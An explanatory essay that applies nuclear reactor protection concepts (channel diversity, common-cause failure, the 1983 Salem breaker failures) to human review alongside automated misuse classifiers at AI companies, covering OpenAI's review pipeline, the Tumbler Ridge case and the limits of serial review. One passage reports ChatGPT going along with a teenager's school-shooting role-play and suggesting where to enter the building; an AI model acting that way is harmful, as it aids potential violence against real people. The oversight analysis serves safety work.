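# Human reviewers as a diverse channel alongside automated misuse classifiers

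## Diverse protection channels and the two roles people play in them

AI developers and online platforms use misuse classifiers, which are automated systems that score prompts, outputs, conversations or accounts for signs of prohibited use. People then review some of the cases that score high. The software and the people can be seen as two layers of protection, so that a violation gets through only if both fail. How much protection the second layer adds depends on how often both fail on the same case.

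Nuclear engineers have worked on this problem since at least 1969. Early that year, the Atomic Energy Commission asked reactor manufacturers to examine their designs for failures that could affect several safeguards at once, according to *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), a guide for reviewers at the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The vocabulary that came from this work can be used to state exactly what a human backup would have to do to count as a second line of protection.

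### Why copies fail together

A reactor protection system quickly shuts a reactor down when conditions become unsafe, which engineers call a trip or a scram. Idaho National Laboratory's *Westinghouse (W) Reactor Protection System (RPS)* divides one common design into four parts: an instrument rack, a logic cabinet with two parallel "trains" of circuitry, the reactor trip breakers, and the control rods. When a reading crosses its limit, relays operate in both trains. If enough relays operate, the logic signals the breakers to open. This cuts the power that holds the rods up, and they drop into the core.

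A channel is one complete path from detecting a dangerous condition to acting on it. *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (Preckshot, 1994, NUREG/CR-6303), a report for the NRC, defines a channel more narrowly, for electronics, as the hardware and software that turn one identifiable sensor signal into one signal for protective action. Under either definition the path starts at the sensor, so a second logic circuit that reads the first circuit's sensor is not a second channel.

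Nuclear plants have several channels for each protective function. An NRC training manual describes two to four instruments per function, physically separated and electrically isolated from each other. This redundancy works well against random failures. If two channels each fail once in a thousand demands, and they fail independently, both will fail together once in a million demands.

A common-cause failure, in which two or more channels fail for one shared reason, invalidates that calculation. Unit 1 of the Salem plant in New Jersey had one in 1983. On February 22, during a startup at 20 percent power, the water level in the steam generators fell and the protection system correctly sent its trip signal. The plant had two trip breakers in series, and opening either one would have dropped the rods, but neither opened. The operators tripped the reactor by hand about three seconds later. On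 February 25, at 12 percent power, both breakers stuck again. The manual trip came after 25 seconds according to the NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, or after about 30 according to the NRC's *Bulletin 83-01* (1983), which the agency issued the same day.

In both breakers, the latch had jammed on the undervoltage trip attachment, a device that opens the breaker when the automatic signal cuts its power. In *Issue 75*, the NRC attributed the failures to excessive wear from improper maintenance.

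The NRC analysis of the two events also contains figures for how closely the trains' failures go together. In its model, before the analysts set both trains to "failed" to represent what had happened, the first train fails on 0.0015 of demands. Given that the first has failed, the second fails with probability 0.19. So:

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed) = 0.0015 × 0.19 ≈ 0.00028

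If the failures had been independent, the second factor would also have been 0.0015, and the product about 0.000002. The shared causes make a joint failure more than a hundred times as likely as that. Almost all of the difference comes from the conditional probability, which nobody can measure by testing either train alone.

The Salem fault was mechanical and slow to develop. Preckshot wrote that engineers could usually assume common-cause failures in older analog equipment would also develop slowly, since corrosion and premature wear typically caused them. That assumption was of limited help at Salem, where single breakers had already stuck twice. It does not hold for software, because identical copies of a program contain identical defects, and an input that triggers a defect in one copy can trigger it in all of them at once. In the NRC's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation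 and Control Systems* (2010), Wood and colleagues wrote that common-cause failures happen when a hidden fault enters several systems and a later event triggers it in more than one of them. They also named flawed requirements as a source of common failure in any technology, since two teams that faithfully follow the same wrong specification will both build the wrong thing. Liu and Ma (2026), in *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, still listed common-cause failures among the challenges of assessing digital plant systems.

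### Six types of diversity

The engineers' answer is diversity: deliberate difference between channels, meant to keep one cause from defeating them all. Preckshot distinguished six types.

- Design diversity: an analog circuit backs up a digital one.
- Equipment diversity: two manufacturers supply computers of fundamentally different designs.
- Functional diversity: one system inserts control rods and another injects boron, which also slows the reaction.
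- Human diversity: different maintenance staff calibrate separate sets of redundant instruments.
- Signal diversity: one channel measures neutron flux and another measures pressure.
- Software diversity: two teams write separate programs to compute when the reactor should trip.

Several of these types of diversity can provide less difference than they appear to. Two suppliers may sell the same circuit board under different labels. Two programming teams may make similar mistakes when they work from the same requirements; Preckshot cited "very sparse" data on this, published by Knight and Leveson in 1986. Diversity of any type also adds little protection without independence. Under Preckshot's method, analysts assume that diverse elements fail together if they depend on one another.

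That last rule applies directly to human review of misuse. If reviewers learn of cases only through the classifier, their difference from it gives no protection against a case it never passes on. This is true even though pairing people with classifiers seems to be an extreme case of design diversity, since the two differ more than analog and digital circuits do.

### The people who build and the people who operate

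Preckshot uses "human diversity", one of the six types of diversity listed, to mean having different people design, install, operate or maintain redundant equipment. Adding a human reviewer does not by itself provide this. If one technician misreads a calibration procedure and then adjusts every instrument in the plant, every instrument will be wrong in the same direction. Having different technicians calibrate separate divisions (the redundant sets of safety equipment) gives some assurance that the same systematic error will not appear in all of them.

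Preckshot ranked the ways to get human diversity by their effect. A different company comes first, then a different management team within the same company, then different designers and programmers, and last different testers and installers. Management ranks high because managers control resources and set the culture everyone else works in. Preckshot also called human diversity the hardest of the six types to assess, and warned against confusing it with quality. A separate organization with little experience of protection systems may well be diverse but also make elementary errors that an experienced one would avoid.

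The history of the Salem breakers shows that having different people do the work does not always prevent a shared error. After a breaker of the same type stuck at another plant, H. B. Robinson, in December 1973, the manufacturer, Westinghouse, issued a technical bulletin on maintenance that suggested a particular lubricant. A month later it withdrew the suggestion because the product contained a thickened mineral oil that would tend to collect dirt. The NRC reprinted the correction in its 1983 bulletin. Any number of technicians could have followed the first bulletin carefully and put the same wrong lubricant on the same part.

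In the 2010 report, Wood and colleagues, who were contractors for the NRC, renamed human diversity "life-cycle" diversity to stop people from confusing it with diversity among plant operators or diversity between human and machine.

Preckshot arranged a plant's instrumentation into four "echelons of defense", the last of which belongs to the operators. The control system keeps the reactor within normal limits. If it fails, the trip system shuts the reactor down. If that fails too, a third set of automatic equipment cools the fuel and protects the barriers that contain radiation. The fourth echelon is the displays, monitors and manual controls that operators use to follow the plant and act on it. It is the slowest of the four and the most flexible. Operators need accurate sensor information, as the automatic systems do, but if they also have the time and means, they can reason about events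 that no designer wrote a rule for.

People played both roles at Salem. Poor maintenance wore out two breakers that should have backed each other up, which is the kind of shared human error that human diversity exists to prevent. Alert operators then used the manual switch in the control room, which opened the breakers through a second device on each one, the shunt trip coil. They would have failed if the switch had worked only through the part that had jammed, the undervoltage attachment. The NRC explained that in some designs of the time, manual signals went to both devices, while automatic signals went only to the undervoltage attachment. Engineers later rewired the Salem system so that the automatic signal would also use the coil.

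The first of the two events also shows that fast human intervention can hide the failure of an automatic system. Because the operators tripped the reactor by hand within three seconds, the plant's investigators looked into the reasons for the manual trip and overlooked the failure of the breakers. The plant started up again with the fault in place. The NRC's analysts also allowed for human failure by keeping their model's default assumption that in one case in ten nobody trips the reactor by hand.

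### Where the misuse reviewer fits

A misuse reviewer is much more like the operator than the diverse design team. The reviewer reads one case at a time and decides whether somebody should act. This is slower than scoring by software but more flexible, since a person can recognize a scheme that appears in no training example. Like an operator, the reviewer also depends on what the screen displays. But operators at Salem could see the steam generator level and stepped in when the automatic trip had failed. If a review queue holds only cases that the classifier has marked, reviewers can't step in when the classifier misses a case, because they never see it.

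To claim human diversity in the nuclear sense, a developer would have to show that different people, using different methods, built the classifier and directed the human review. The staff who write the reviewers' instructions and check their work would have to be different from the staff who chose the classifier's categories and labelled its training examples. On Preckshot's ranking, an outside company would count for more than a second team under the same manager. Even then, both groups might work from the same usage policy. The NRC lists identical requirements among the conditions that leave redundant digital systems open to common-cause failure, and a shared usage policy is an identical requirement. If the policy omits a form of fraud, a classifier trained on it and a reviewer who follows it exactly may both let that fraud through.

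A reviewer is comparable to the operator only if they have independent information and time to act. They would need to see the conversation itself, and perhaps the account's history, instead of a score and a short extract chosen by the classifier. Seeing the classifier's verdict first can also sway a person toward it, an effect known as automation bias. A review two days after a user has received dangerous instructions may still lead to a ban, but it comes too late to withhold the answer. The NRC accepts manual action as a diverse backup only under conditions on both information and time.

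A developer can give reviewers independent information without independent judgment, or the reverse. Reviewers at an outside contractor didn't build the classifier, but if they see only extracts it chose, they have no independent information. In-house staff who can open any account do have that information, but they may share the classifier's blind spots if the team that trained it also taught them what a violation looks like. If the developer also trains the classifier on its reviewers' past decisions, the reviewers are both shaping the classifier and checking it, and it may repeat their own mistakes back to them.

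A misuse classifier usually gives each case a score, and the developer sets a threshold above which a case is flagged as a possible violation. For example, a question about toxic chemicals that scores 0.62 is flagged if the threshold is 0.6 but not if it is 0.7. Each case then ends in one of four ways.

| | Classifier flags the case | Classifier does not flag the case |
|---|---|---|
| The case is a violation | Correct flag | Miss |
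| The case is harmless | False alarm | Correct pass |

Lowering the classifier's threshold catches some misuse it would have missed but also causes some false alarms, so moving the threshold alone cannot reduce both kinds of error. Reactor engineers face the same two kinds of error. The NRC distinguishes common-cause failures that stop a safety function from working when the plant needs it from those that trigger it for no valid reason.

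The table applies to human reviewers too, with their verdicts in place of the flags. Reviewers also have misses and false alarms, and a developer can measure how often each occurs. Those rates alone don't determine how much protection the reviewers add, because that also depends on whether they miss the same violations as the classifier. Suppose that a classifier misses ten violations out of a hundred, and that reviewers who read the same hundred cases without its help also miss ten. If they miss the same ten, the reviewers catch nothing that the classifier missed. If the two sets of ten don't overlap, the classifier and the reviewers together catch all hundred.

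## How a flagged conversation reaches a human reviewer

Reviewers can only catch violations that reach them, so their value as a second layer depends on how cases get to them. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) outlines one such route in a post about how the company handles users who may be violent. Software makes the early decisions and people make most of the later ones. The table lists the stages in order, with some details from OpenAI's other posts and from press reports.

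| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time detection | A single prompt, image or reply | A flag, a blocked reply, an ended chat, or nothing | Software |
| Slower monitoring | Long conversations and an account's behavior over time | A flag on a conversation or account, or nothing | Software |
| Ranking | Flagged cases | A queue with the highest scores first | Software |
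| First review | One flagged case and its context | Dismissal, enforcement or escalation | A trained reviewer |
| Investigation | An escalated case | An assessment of how dangerous the user is | Specialists with structured criteria |
| Action | The flag or the assessment | A warning, pause, ban or report to police | Software for some measures, staff and managers for others |
| Appeal | The user's objection | The same decision or a new one | The company |

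### From a message to the queue

The quickest checks work on single messages during the conversation. In its post on combating online child sexual exploitation, OpenAI lists "prompt-level detection" separately from classifiers that consider context and from "abuse monitoring". A prompt-level check can block an answer before any employee knows about the request. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports a newer measure of this kind, in which ChatGPT will be able to automatically end a chat that shows signs of someone fixating on violence. If several of one user's chats end this way, OpenAI may pause the account.

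Slower monitoring covers more material. Questions about when a school's doors open and about ammunition are unremarkable separately, but may be concerning if the same account asks them a week apart. OpenAI gives this reason in its April post for looking across long conversations and between separate ones. It says it uses classifiers, reasoning models (language models that work through a problem in steps before answering), blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files.

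These tools miss different things, so the automated stages have some diversity before a person is involved. Hash-matching can't recognize an image that nobody has catalogued, but a classifier that examines the picture itself can. OpenAI released such a classifier for child sexual abuse material in November 2026, alongside *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*.

Kumari reports in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* that the same classifier gives each image a risk score, which reviewers use to decide what to examine first. OpenAI said that in early internal evaluations the classifier cut the number of images needing review by 48 percent while finding roughly as many abusive images as the company's existing system. It also said that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse, which is consistent with that reduction.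 If the old system sent reviewers 1,000 images, 100 of them abusive, the new one would send 520, still with about 100 abusive images, and the share would rise from 10 percent to about 19 percent.

That greatly reduces the load on people whose job is to look at such images. But the evaluation compares the system only with an older automated one. Abusive images that both systems score as harmless appear in neither count, so the evaluation can't show how many there are.

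For child exploitation, OpenAI also states that expert review "occurs only when a classifier flags potential abuse". This is serial review, in which people see only the cases that the classifier has flagged. The alternative is parallel review, in which cases can reach people whether or not the classifier flagged them. The next section covers how serial review affects misses.

OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, suggests that they set up a network of trusted outside experts, such as the Internet Watch Foundation and other hotlines, who can flag cases themselves. A hotline analyst can find an image on a website without the developer's classifier, so the analyst's report can bring the image to a reviewer even if the classifier has scored it as harmless.

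Chatbot conversations are harder to monitor through user reports than social network posts are. Thousands of people may see a post, and any of them can report it. Usually only the user sees a private chat, and a user who is planning a crime is unlikely to report it.

### The first reviewer

When the software flags a conversation or account, a trained employee or contractor assesses it in context. OpenAI says the reviewer considers the content of the exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant behavior over time. The reviewer can dismiss the case, give it low priority, find a violation, or escalate it for more detailed review. Reviewers have limited access to user information and work inside secure systems. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* quotes an earlier OpenAI post that mentions "a small team" with the authority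 to take action.

OpenAI says it uses people at this stage because automated systems may pick up a worrying signal without fully capturing intent or nuance. So the reviewer's main job is to sort real violations from false alarms, which is a narrower job than a reactor operator's.

Sorting flags can be difficult even when everything is public. *Platforms on the hook?* (Vargas Penagos, 2025) recounts a Facebook case that began in May 2023, when a Pakistani politician told parliament that public officials, himself included, should face "sacrifice" and "hanging" for their part in a political crisis. A news outlet posted the video, and people shared it about 20,000 times. Automated systems at Meta, Facebook's owner, flagged it 45 times as a possible breach of the rules on violence and incitement. Two human reviewers then looked at it, and only one found a violation. Meta's policy and subject-matter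 experts reviewed it again and found no violation. Meta referred the case to its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, and the Board agreed with the experts.

Forty-five flags may be little more evidence than one, because a classifier that scores the same video repeatedly will make the same mistake each time, as identical copies of a program in a reactor would. The two reviewers disagreed although they had the same video and the same rules. Their disagreement was useful because it showed that a single reviewer's verdict would have depended on who happened to open the case.

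### Investigation, action and appeal

Only a small share of cases go on to a specialist. OpenAI says that when a case shows signs of serious real-world harm, staff investigate it in depth and assess the overall risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. The company notifies police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others.

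Investigators can also look beyond the conversation that started the case. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a website with copied academic work and an index that rated countries' "sovereignty" in a way that favored Russia. OpenAI banned a cluster of accounts. Much of the evidence was outside ChatGPT, so a classifier that scores chats would not have found it.

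Kumari describes escalating penalties for attempts to get sexual material involving children. When the system flags one, ChatGPT removes the conversation, shows a warning that points to support services and pauses access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, closure of the account and a report to law enforcement. For violence, OpenAI says it aims to revoke access immediately once it finds an offense that warrants a ban. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the person from opening new ones.

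Constantin reported that since July 2026, parents with linked accounts have also received an alert if OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence. A separate alert covers acute distress, and both software and trained reviewers help detect the signs. According to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*, the non-profit Common Sense Media found in October 2026 that ChatGPT's teen version often alerted parents late or not at all about conversations on suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. A slow classifier, a long queue or a hesitant reviewer could delay an alert, and a parent can't tell which is responsible.

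Users can appeal, and OpenAI says it reviews appeals "to confirm the outcome". An appeal can correct a false alarm, because someone who has lost an account has a reason to complain, but users don't appeal when a reviewer wrongly dismisses a case against them. The errors the company learns about through appeals are therefore nearly all false alarms.

### What the reviewer reads

In its April post, OpenAI lists what reviewers consider but does not describe what they see on screen. There are several possibilities, and a screen can combine them.

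- The raw conversation contains everything both sides wrote. It takes the longest to read.
- An excerpt contains the flagged message and perhaps a few on either side. Anything earlier or later is out of view.
- A highlighted passage marks suspicious lines within the full text. The rest is there, but a hurried reader may skip it.
- A score or category, such as "violence, 0.93", gives the machine's conclusion without the evidence for it.
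- A model-written summary replaces the conversation with a paragraph about it.

Scores and labels can sway reviewers, as discussed in a later section. Summaries can also omit details, and even a reviewer who isn't swayed can't judge what was left out.

Suppose a user spends 200 messages writing a story about a school shooting, and in message 140 asks what time the side entrance of a real, named school is unlocked. A model summarizes the conversation as "User is writing violent fiction set in a school. No real target." The reviewer reads the summary, agrees that fiction is allowed and closes the case. That decision is reasonable given the summary, but it is wrong because the summary left out the question about the real school.

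A little notation shows why better reviewers would not solve this. Call the conversation x and its summary s(x). A reviewer who reads only the summary makes a decision that depends on nothing else:

decision = f(s(x))

If a harmless conversation (x₁) and a dangerous one (x₂) produce the same summary, then s(x₁) = s(x₂), so f(s(x₁)) = f(s(x₂)), and the reviewer has to treat both alike. Training, experience and care can change f, the way the reviewer judges what is on the screen, but they can't help the reviewer distinguish two conversations that look identical there.

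If the model's summaries leave out the decisive detail in 5 of every 100 dangerous conversations, a perfect reader of those summaries still misses those 5, and so does a second perfect reader, because both read the same summaries. A developer might also summarize the summaries to cover months of activity on one account, which loses more detail. If each layer keeps the decisive detail 95 percent of the time, and their omissions are unrelated, the detail survives both in about 90 percent of cases (0.95 × 0.95).

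The loss is likely to be worst where the reviewer is needed most. Suppose a user calls a planned attack "the recital", and the model doesn't detect the meaning, so it doesn't flag those messages. If another remark gets the conversation flagged, the same model may well leave the recital out of its summary. The reviewer then has the same blind spot as the classifier, through no fault of their own. A link from the summary to the full conversation helps only if the reviewer has the time and a reason to open it.

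OpenAI already has a specialized model write "safety summaries" in serious cases of suicide risk, self-harm or possible harm to others, according to the website NeuronFeed. ChatGPT uses these summaries to take earlier conversations into account when it answers. If a developer gave reviewers notes like these instead of the chats, the reviewers would depend on the specialized model's choices in the way just described.

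Selection can also affect what police receive. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes the arrest of a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, whom the authorities accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. OpenAI had passed information to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI supplied only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is correct, investigators lacked context they needed to interpret his messages, since one such as "yes, tell me more" can be alarming or innocent depending on the reply before it.

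### Tumbler Ridge

The best-documented case to pass through OpenAI's pipeline is that of Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, whom police identified as the suspect in one of the deadliest mass shootings in Canadian history. The attack killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on February 10, 2026. Van Rootselaar allegedly shot her mother and half-brother at home, then killed five students and a staff member at the local secondary school before apparently killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

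Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, which relays reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, describes how one user's conversations reached human reviewers. In June 2025, Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. The automated system flagged the conversations, and about a dozen employees eventually reviewed them. Some saw a possible real-world threat and wanted to tell the Canadian authorities, while others doubted that the case met the company's standard for doing so. Leaders decided not to tell the authorities, and OpenAI banned the account.

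A spokeswoman later described the standard as "a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". The risk had to be both credible and imminent, so a believable threat could fail the test if nothing showed when the person might act. The Star's *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures* (2026) reported that OpenAI said the flag came from systems that look for use of its models "in furtherance of violent activities". The company gave no further details of how those systems work.

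*OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that plaintiffs who have since sued OpenAI allege that the flag was for "gun violence activity and attack planning", that an internal safety team recommended sending the chat logs to police, and that leaders vetoed the recommendation to protect the company's reputation. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports a further claim that the veto came from the global affairs team under Chris Lehane, a veteran political strategist. OpenAI denies this. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that Lehane had no part in the original referral decision and that the investigators do not report to him.

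In both versions, an automated system flagged the conversations, people read them, and at least some of those people wanted to call the police. The versions differ on how united the reviewers were, who overruled them and why. Those differences matter for judging the company, but the shared facts are enough to show where in the pipeline the case stopped.

A more accurate classifier would have changed nothing in June 2025, because the existing one had already sent the right account to the right people. The case stopped at the decision to act, so, as at the Salem reactor, a correct signal did not lead to action.

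Unlike a trip breaker, OpenAI's leaders had to weigh a user's privacy against a danger they could not measure. They also lacked information that might have changed their minds. Police had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had once temporarily removed firearms from it. A referral would have let police consider the chats alongside that history. Nobody can know whether it would have prevented the attack, since officers who already knew her might have judged the chats no more urgent than OpenAI did.

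The ban, which came in the last part of the pipeline, also failed. OpenAI disclosed after the shooting that Van Rootselaar had opened a second account, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. A ban protects other people only if it keeps the user out, and even then the user can turn to another company's chatbot. It also means the company can no longer monitor someone it has just judged to be dangerous.

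### The lawsuits and OpenAI's changes

After the shooting, OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. Canadian ministers called in OpenAI's safety team, and on February 26 the company wrote to Evan Solomon, the minister for artificial intelligence, that it had made its referral criteria more flexible. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for staff to see a potential risk of imminent violence. OpenAI wrote that under the new protocol it would refer the account it had banned in June 2025. The Decoder reported that the company also promised a direct line to Canadian police and better detection of people who evade bans.

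OpenAI did not make clear when it had changed the criteria, and Global News got no answer when it asked for the date. If the company had loosened its rules in the autumn of 2025, for example, staff could have reviewed the cases they had closed under the old rules, including this one. Someone has to decide to reopen old cases, because a new threshold automatically affects only new ones.

In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town of Tumbler Ridge, writing that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" (quoted in Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*). The company published its account of the review process on April 28, without mentioning the town. Families began filing suits in San Francisco the next day. OpenAI told Engadget it had strengthened how it assesses and escalates threats and how it detects repeat violators (*Families of Tumbler Ridge shooting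 victims sue OpenAI*).

Teachers, students and a principal who were at the school filed more suits on September 2. British Columbia sued later that month. By then there were 37 other American lawsuits over the shooting, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The province wants damages, changes to ChatGPT and the chat logs. The attorney general said OpenAI had refused to give the logs to the provincial government, though it had shared them with the federal police (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). Until the logs become public, outsiders can't judge for themselves how clear the warning was.

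OpenAI has cited the user's privacy as a reason for its caution. The province argues in its complaint that the privacy policy in force in June 2025 already allowed the company to share personal data with authorities to protect the public. The policy did not require the company to call the police, so that decision depended on the company's own threshold.

The complaint also targets the Model Spec, OpenAI's guidelines for how its models should behave. According to the province, these guidelines included an instruction for ChatGPT to "assume best intentions". OpenAI's April post on enforcement contains a similar presumption about its users. A company has good reasons to trust its customers by default, but if the model, the classifier and the reviewers all start from that presumption, it becomes a shared requirement that can make different channels fail together.

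### How often OpenAI calls the police

OpenAI's staff also disagreed about cases other than Tumbler Ridge. Mint, an Indian newspaper that also relayed the *Journal*'s reporting, described a meeting in the summer of 2025 at which employees from investigations, operations, product policy and legal reviewed about ten cases to decide when to involve the police. At the time, the company typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year. The investigators wanted to refer far more, while the legal team argued for users' privacy. OpenAI has also pointed to the distress that unannounced police visits can cause a young person and their family.

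Two of the cases show how hard it was to decide which ones to report. OpenAI had reported a high-school student in Tennessee who appeared to be planning a school shooting. It did not report a teenager in Texas who role-played one with ChatGPT for hours, uploading a map of his school and pictures of himself with a gun. ChatGPT reportedly went along with it and suggested where to enter the building, so the real-time stage failed, although the case later reached human reviewers. As far as employees know, the Texan has not harmed anyone, but that doesn't settle whether a police visit would have been a false alarm or justified by what officers found.

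OpenAI said on October 30, 2026 that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of the year. That is roughly 25 to 50 times the older rate, which works out to between 4 and 8 a quarter. A looser threshold could explain the rise, but so could more users, better detection or a broader definition of a referral. The figures also come from different sources, the older from people who spoke to a newspaper and the newer from the company itself.

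Rijo points out that OpenAI gave the total without the countries involved, the number of arrests, the number of conversations behind the referrals or any earlier quarter for comparison. To support its claim that referrals were disrupting violent plots, the company linked to two news stories, one about the Brazilian farmer. It has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, with the first due in early 2027, but has not committed to publishing referral counts by country or the number of bans.

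OpenAI makes far more reports about child abuse than reports to law enforcement. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026 to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for such material. That is about 700 a day, compared with roughly two a day to law enforcement in the third quarter. An abusive image is usually a violation in itself, and software can match many of them to known files. Reviewers need far more judgment to assess a violent conversation, because it is evidence of what someone may do later.

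At two referrals a day, senior staff could read every referred conversation in full. To show how much attention the cases that aren't referred get, OpenAI would have to publish how many conversations its systems flag for violence, how many of those a person opens, and how many the first reviewer closes.

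## Which cases the classifier lets reviewers see

Under OpenAI's rule for child exploitation, experts see a case only after a classifier has flagged it, which is an example of serial review. In parallel review, cases can also reach people by a route that doesn't depend on the flag. Even with the same classifier and staff, the two arrangements can let very different numbers of violations through.

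### What each arrangement can catch

Let c be the share of violations that the classifier flags, and r the share of those flagged violations that reviewers confirm. If a company uses serial review and acts only on confirmed cases, it catches a violation only when both steps succeed:

share caught = c × r

Since r can't be more than 1, the share caught can't be more than c, the classifier's own catch rate. Better reviewers can only bring the share closer to that limit. The two trip breakers at Salem were also in series, but either one could shut the reactor down alone, whereas in this form of serial review, the classifier and the reviewer must both work.

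In parallel review, suppose that either a flag or a reviewer's verdict is enough for the company to act. A violation then gets through only if both channels miss it. Let m be the conditional miss rate, which here is how often reviewers miss a violation among those the classifier missed:

share missed = (1 − c) × m

Under serial review, m is 1 because reviewers never see the classifier's misses. If reviewers read everything and their misses were independent of the classifier's, m would equal their ordinary miss rate.

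Suppose a chatbot company handles 1,000,000 conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier flags 1,000 conversations, including 90 of the harmful ones. Reviewers read all 1,000 and confirm 81 of the 90 harmful ones, or 90 percent.

| Arrangement | What has to work | Harmful conversations caught | Uncaught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action waits for the reviewer | Classifier and reviewer | 81 | 19 |
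| The automatic block stands alone | Classifier | 90 | 10 |
| An independent person, who misses 10 percent, also reads everything | Classifier or reader | 99 | 1 |

If the company waits for reviewers to approve each automatic block, the number caught falls from 90 to 81. It also falls to 81 if blocks take effect at once but reviewers can lift them, because reviewers will wrongly lift nine.

Reviewers add protection for innocent users. Of the 1,000 flags, 910 are false alarms. If reviewers correctly dismiss 95 percent of these, about 46 innocent users are affected instead of 910. For most kinds of misuse, sparing more than 860 people is probably worth missing nine violations. It may not be for requests that could help someone make a biological weapon. A company can also leave the automatic block in place and have reviewers decide only whether to ban the account.

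The arrangement in the last row is far better at catching misuse, but no company could run it. At two minutes each, reading a million conversations a day would take about 33,000 hours, or more than 4,000 eight-hour shifts. If readers wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless conversations, they would also raise about 10,000 false alarms a day, roughly 11 times as many as the classifier.

A cheaper option is to keep serial review and lower the classifier's threshold. Suppose this raises the number of flags to 5,000 and the number of harmful conversations among them to 96. If reviewers still confirm 90 percent of the harmful conversations, they would catch about 86, five more than before, but their queue would be five times as long. A smaller share of the queue would also be real violations, which can change how often reviewers make mistakes.

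### Why the queue can't reveal misses

The company in the example knows of 81 violations, and its classifier flagged all of them. If the company calculates the classifier's catch rate from these violations, it gets 100 percent, but the true rate is 90 percent. It would still get 100 percent if the classifier had missed 10,000 violations, because the queue would contain the same 1,000 conversations.

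Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises when doctors mostly confirm a diagnosis in patients whose screening test was positive. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example with 500 patients who have a scan for cancer:

- The scan is abnormal in 100 patients. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50.
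- The scan is normal in 400 patients. Of these, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5.

Among the patients who had biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91 percent. But three-quarters of the patients with an abnormal scan had a biopsy, compared with only a tenth of those with a normal scan. To correct for this, the researchers apply the cancer rate among the biopsied patients in each group to the whole group. That gives about 67 cancers among the 100 patients with abnormal scans (two-thirds) and 50 among the 400 with normal scans (one-eighth). By this estimate, the scan detected about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57 percent.

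The corrected figure depends heavily on a few patients. It would be 77 percent if two of the 40 biopsies had found cancer instead of five, 87 percent if one had, and 100 percent if none had. Cronin and Vickers found a real example in a 2004 study of a cervical cancer test, which reported a corrected detection rate of 100 percent. One missed cancer among the patients checked would have lowered that rate to 70 percent.

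Under strict serial review, the company has even less information than these researchers had. Nobody checks unflagged conversations, so the correction would require dividing zero by zero.

Machine learning researchers study a closely related issue called the selective labels problem, in which past decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes it using the example of bail. A court can't learn whether a defendant would have failed to appear unless the judge released that person. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the core of the problem as having to evaluate a new system with data collected under the old one.

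Statistical corrections exist, but they need assumptions that serial review breaks. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers only partial answers in the general case. It offers exact ones when recorded information accounts for which cases have labels and every kind of case has some real chance of getting a label, a condition called strict overlap. In a serial queue, cases below the threshold have no chance of getting a label.

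The enforcement figures that companies publish have the same gap. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its page *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Users filed 398,000 appeals and the company overturned 42,000 bans, so about 11 percent of appeals succeeded. In the second half of 2024, according to Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), the company banned 1.1 million accounts and received 36,000 appeals. It overturned 1,500 bans, about 4 percent of those appealed.

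The higher success rate could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes, that it became readier to admit them, or that a different mix of people appealed. In each case, the rate is evidence about false alarms, as is an internal overturn rate, which measures how often reviewers reject a flag. Neither rate measures misses, and nor does the number of bans. Anthropic reported 1.45 million bans for the second half of 2025, and the figure rose almost eightfold in the following six months. That could reflect more misuse, better detection or wider rules, and the number of violating accounts that escaped detection could have risen or fallen at the same time.

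### Sampling the unflagged traffic

The direct way to measure misses is to read some conversations that the classifier passed. In the example, the classifier passes 999,000 conversations a day, 10 of which are harmful. If reviewers read 1,000 of these at random each day, they can expect to find about one miss every 100 days.

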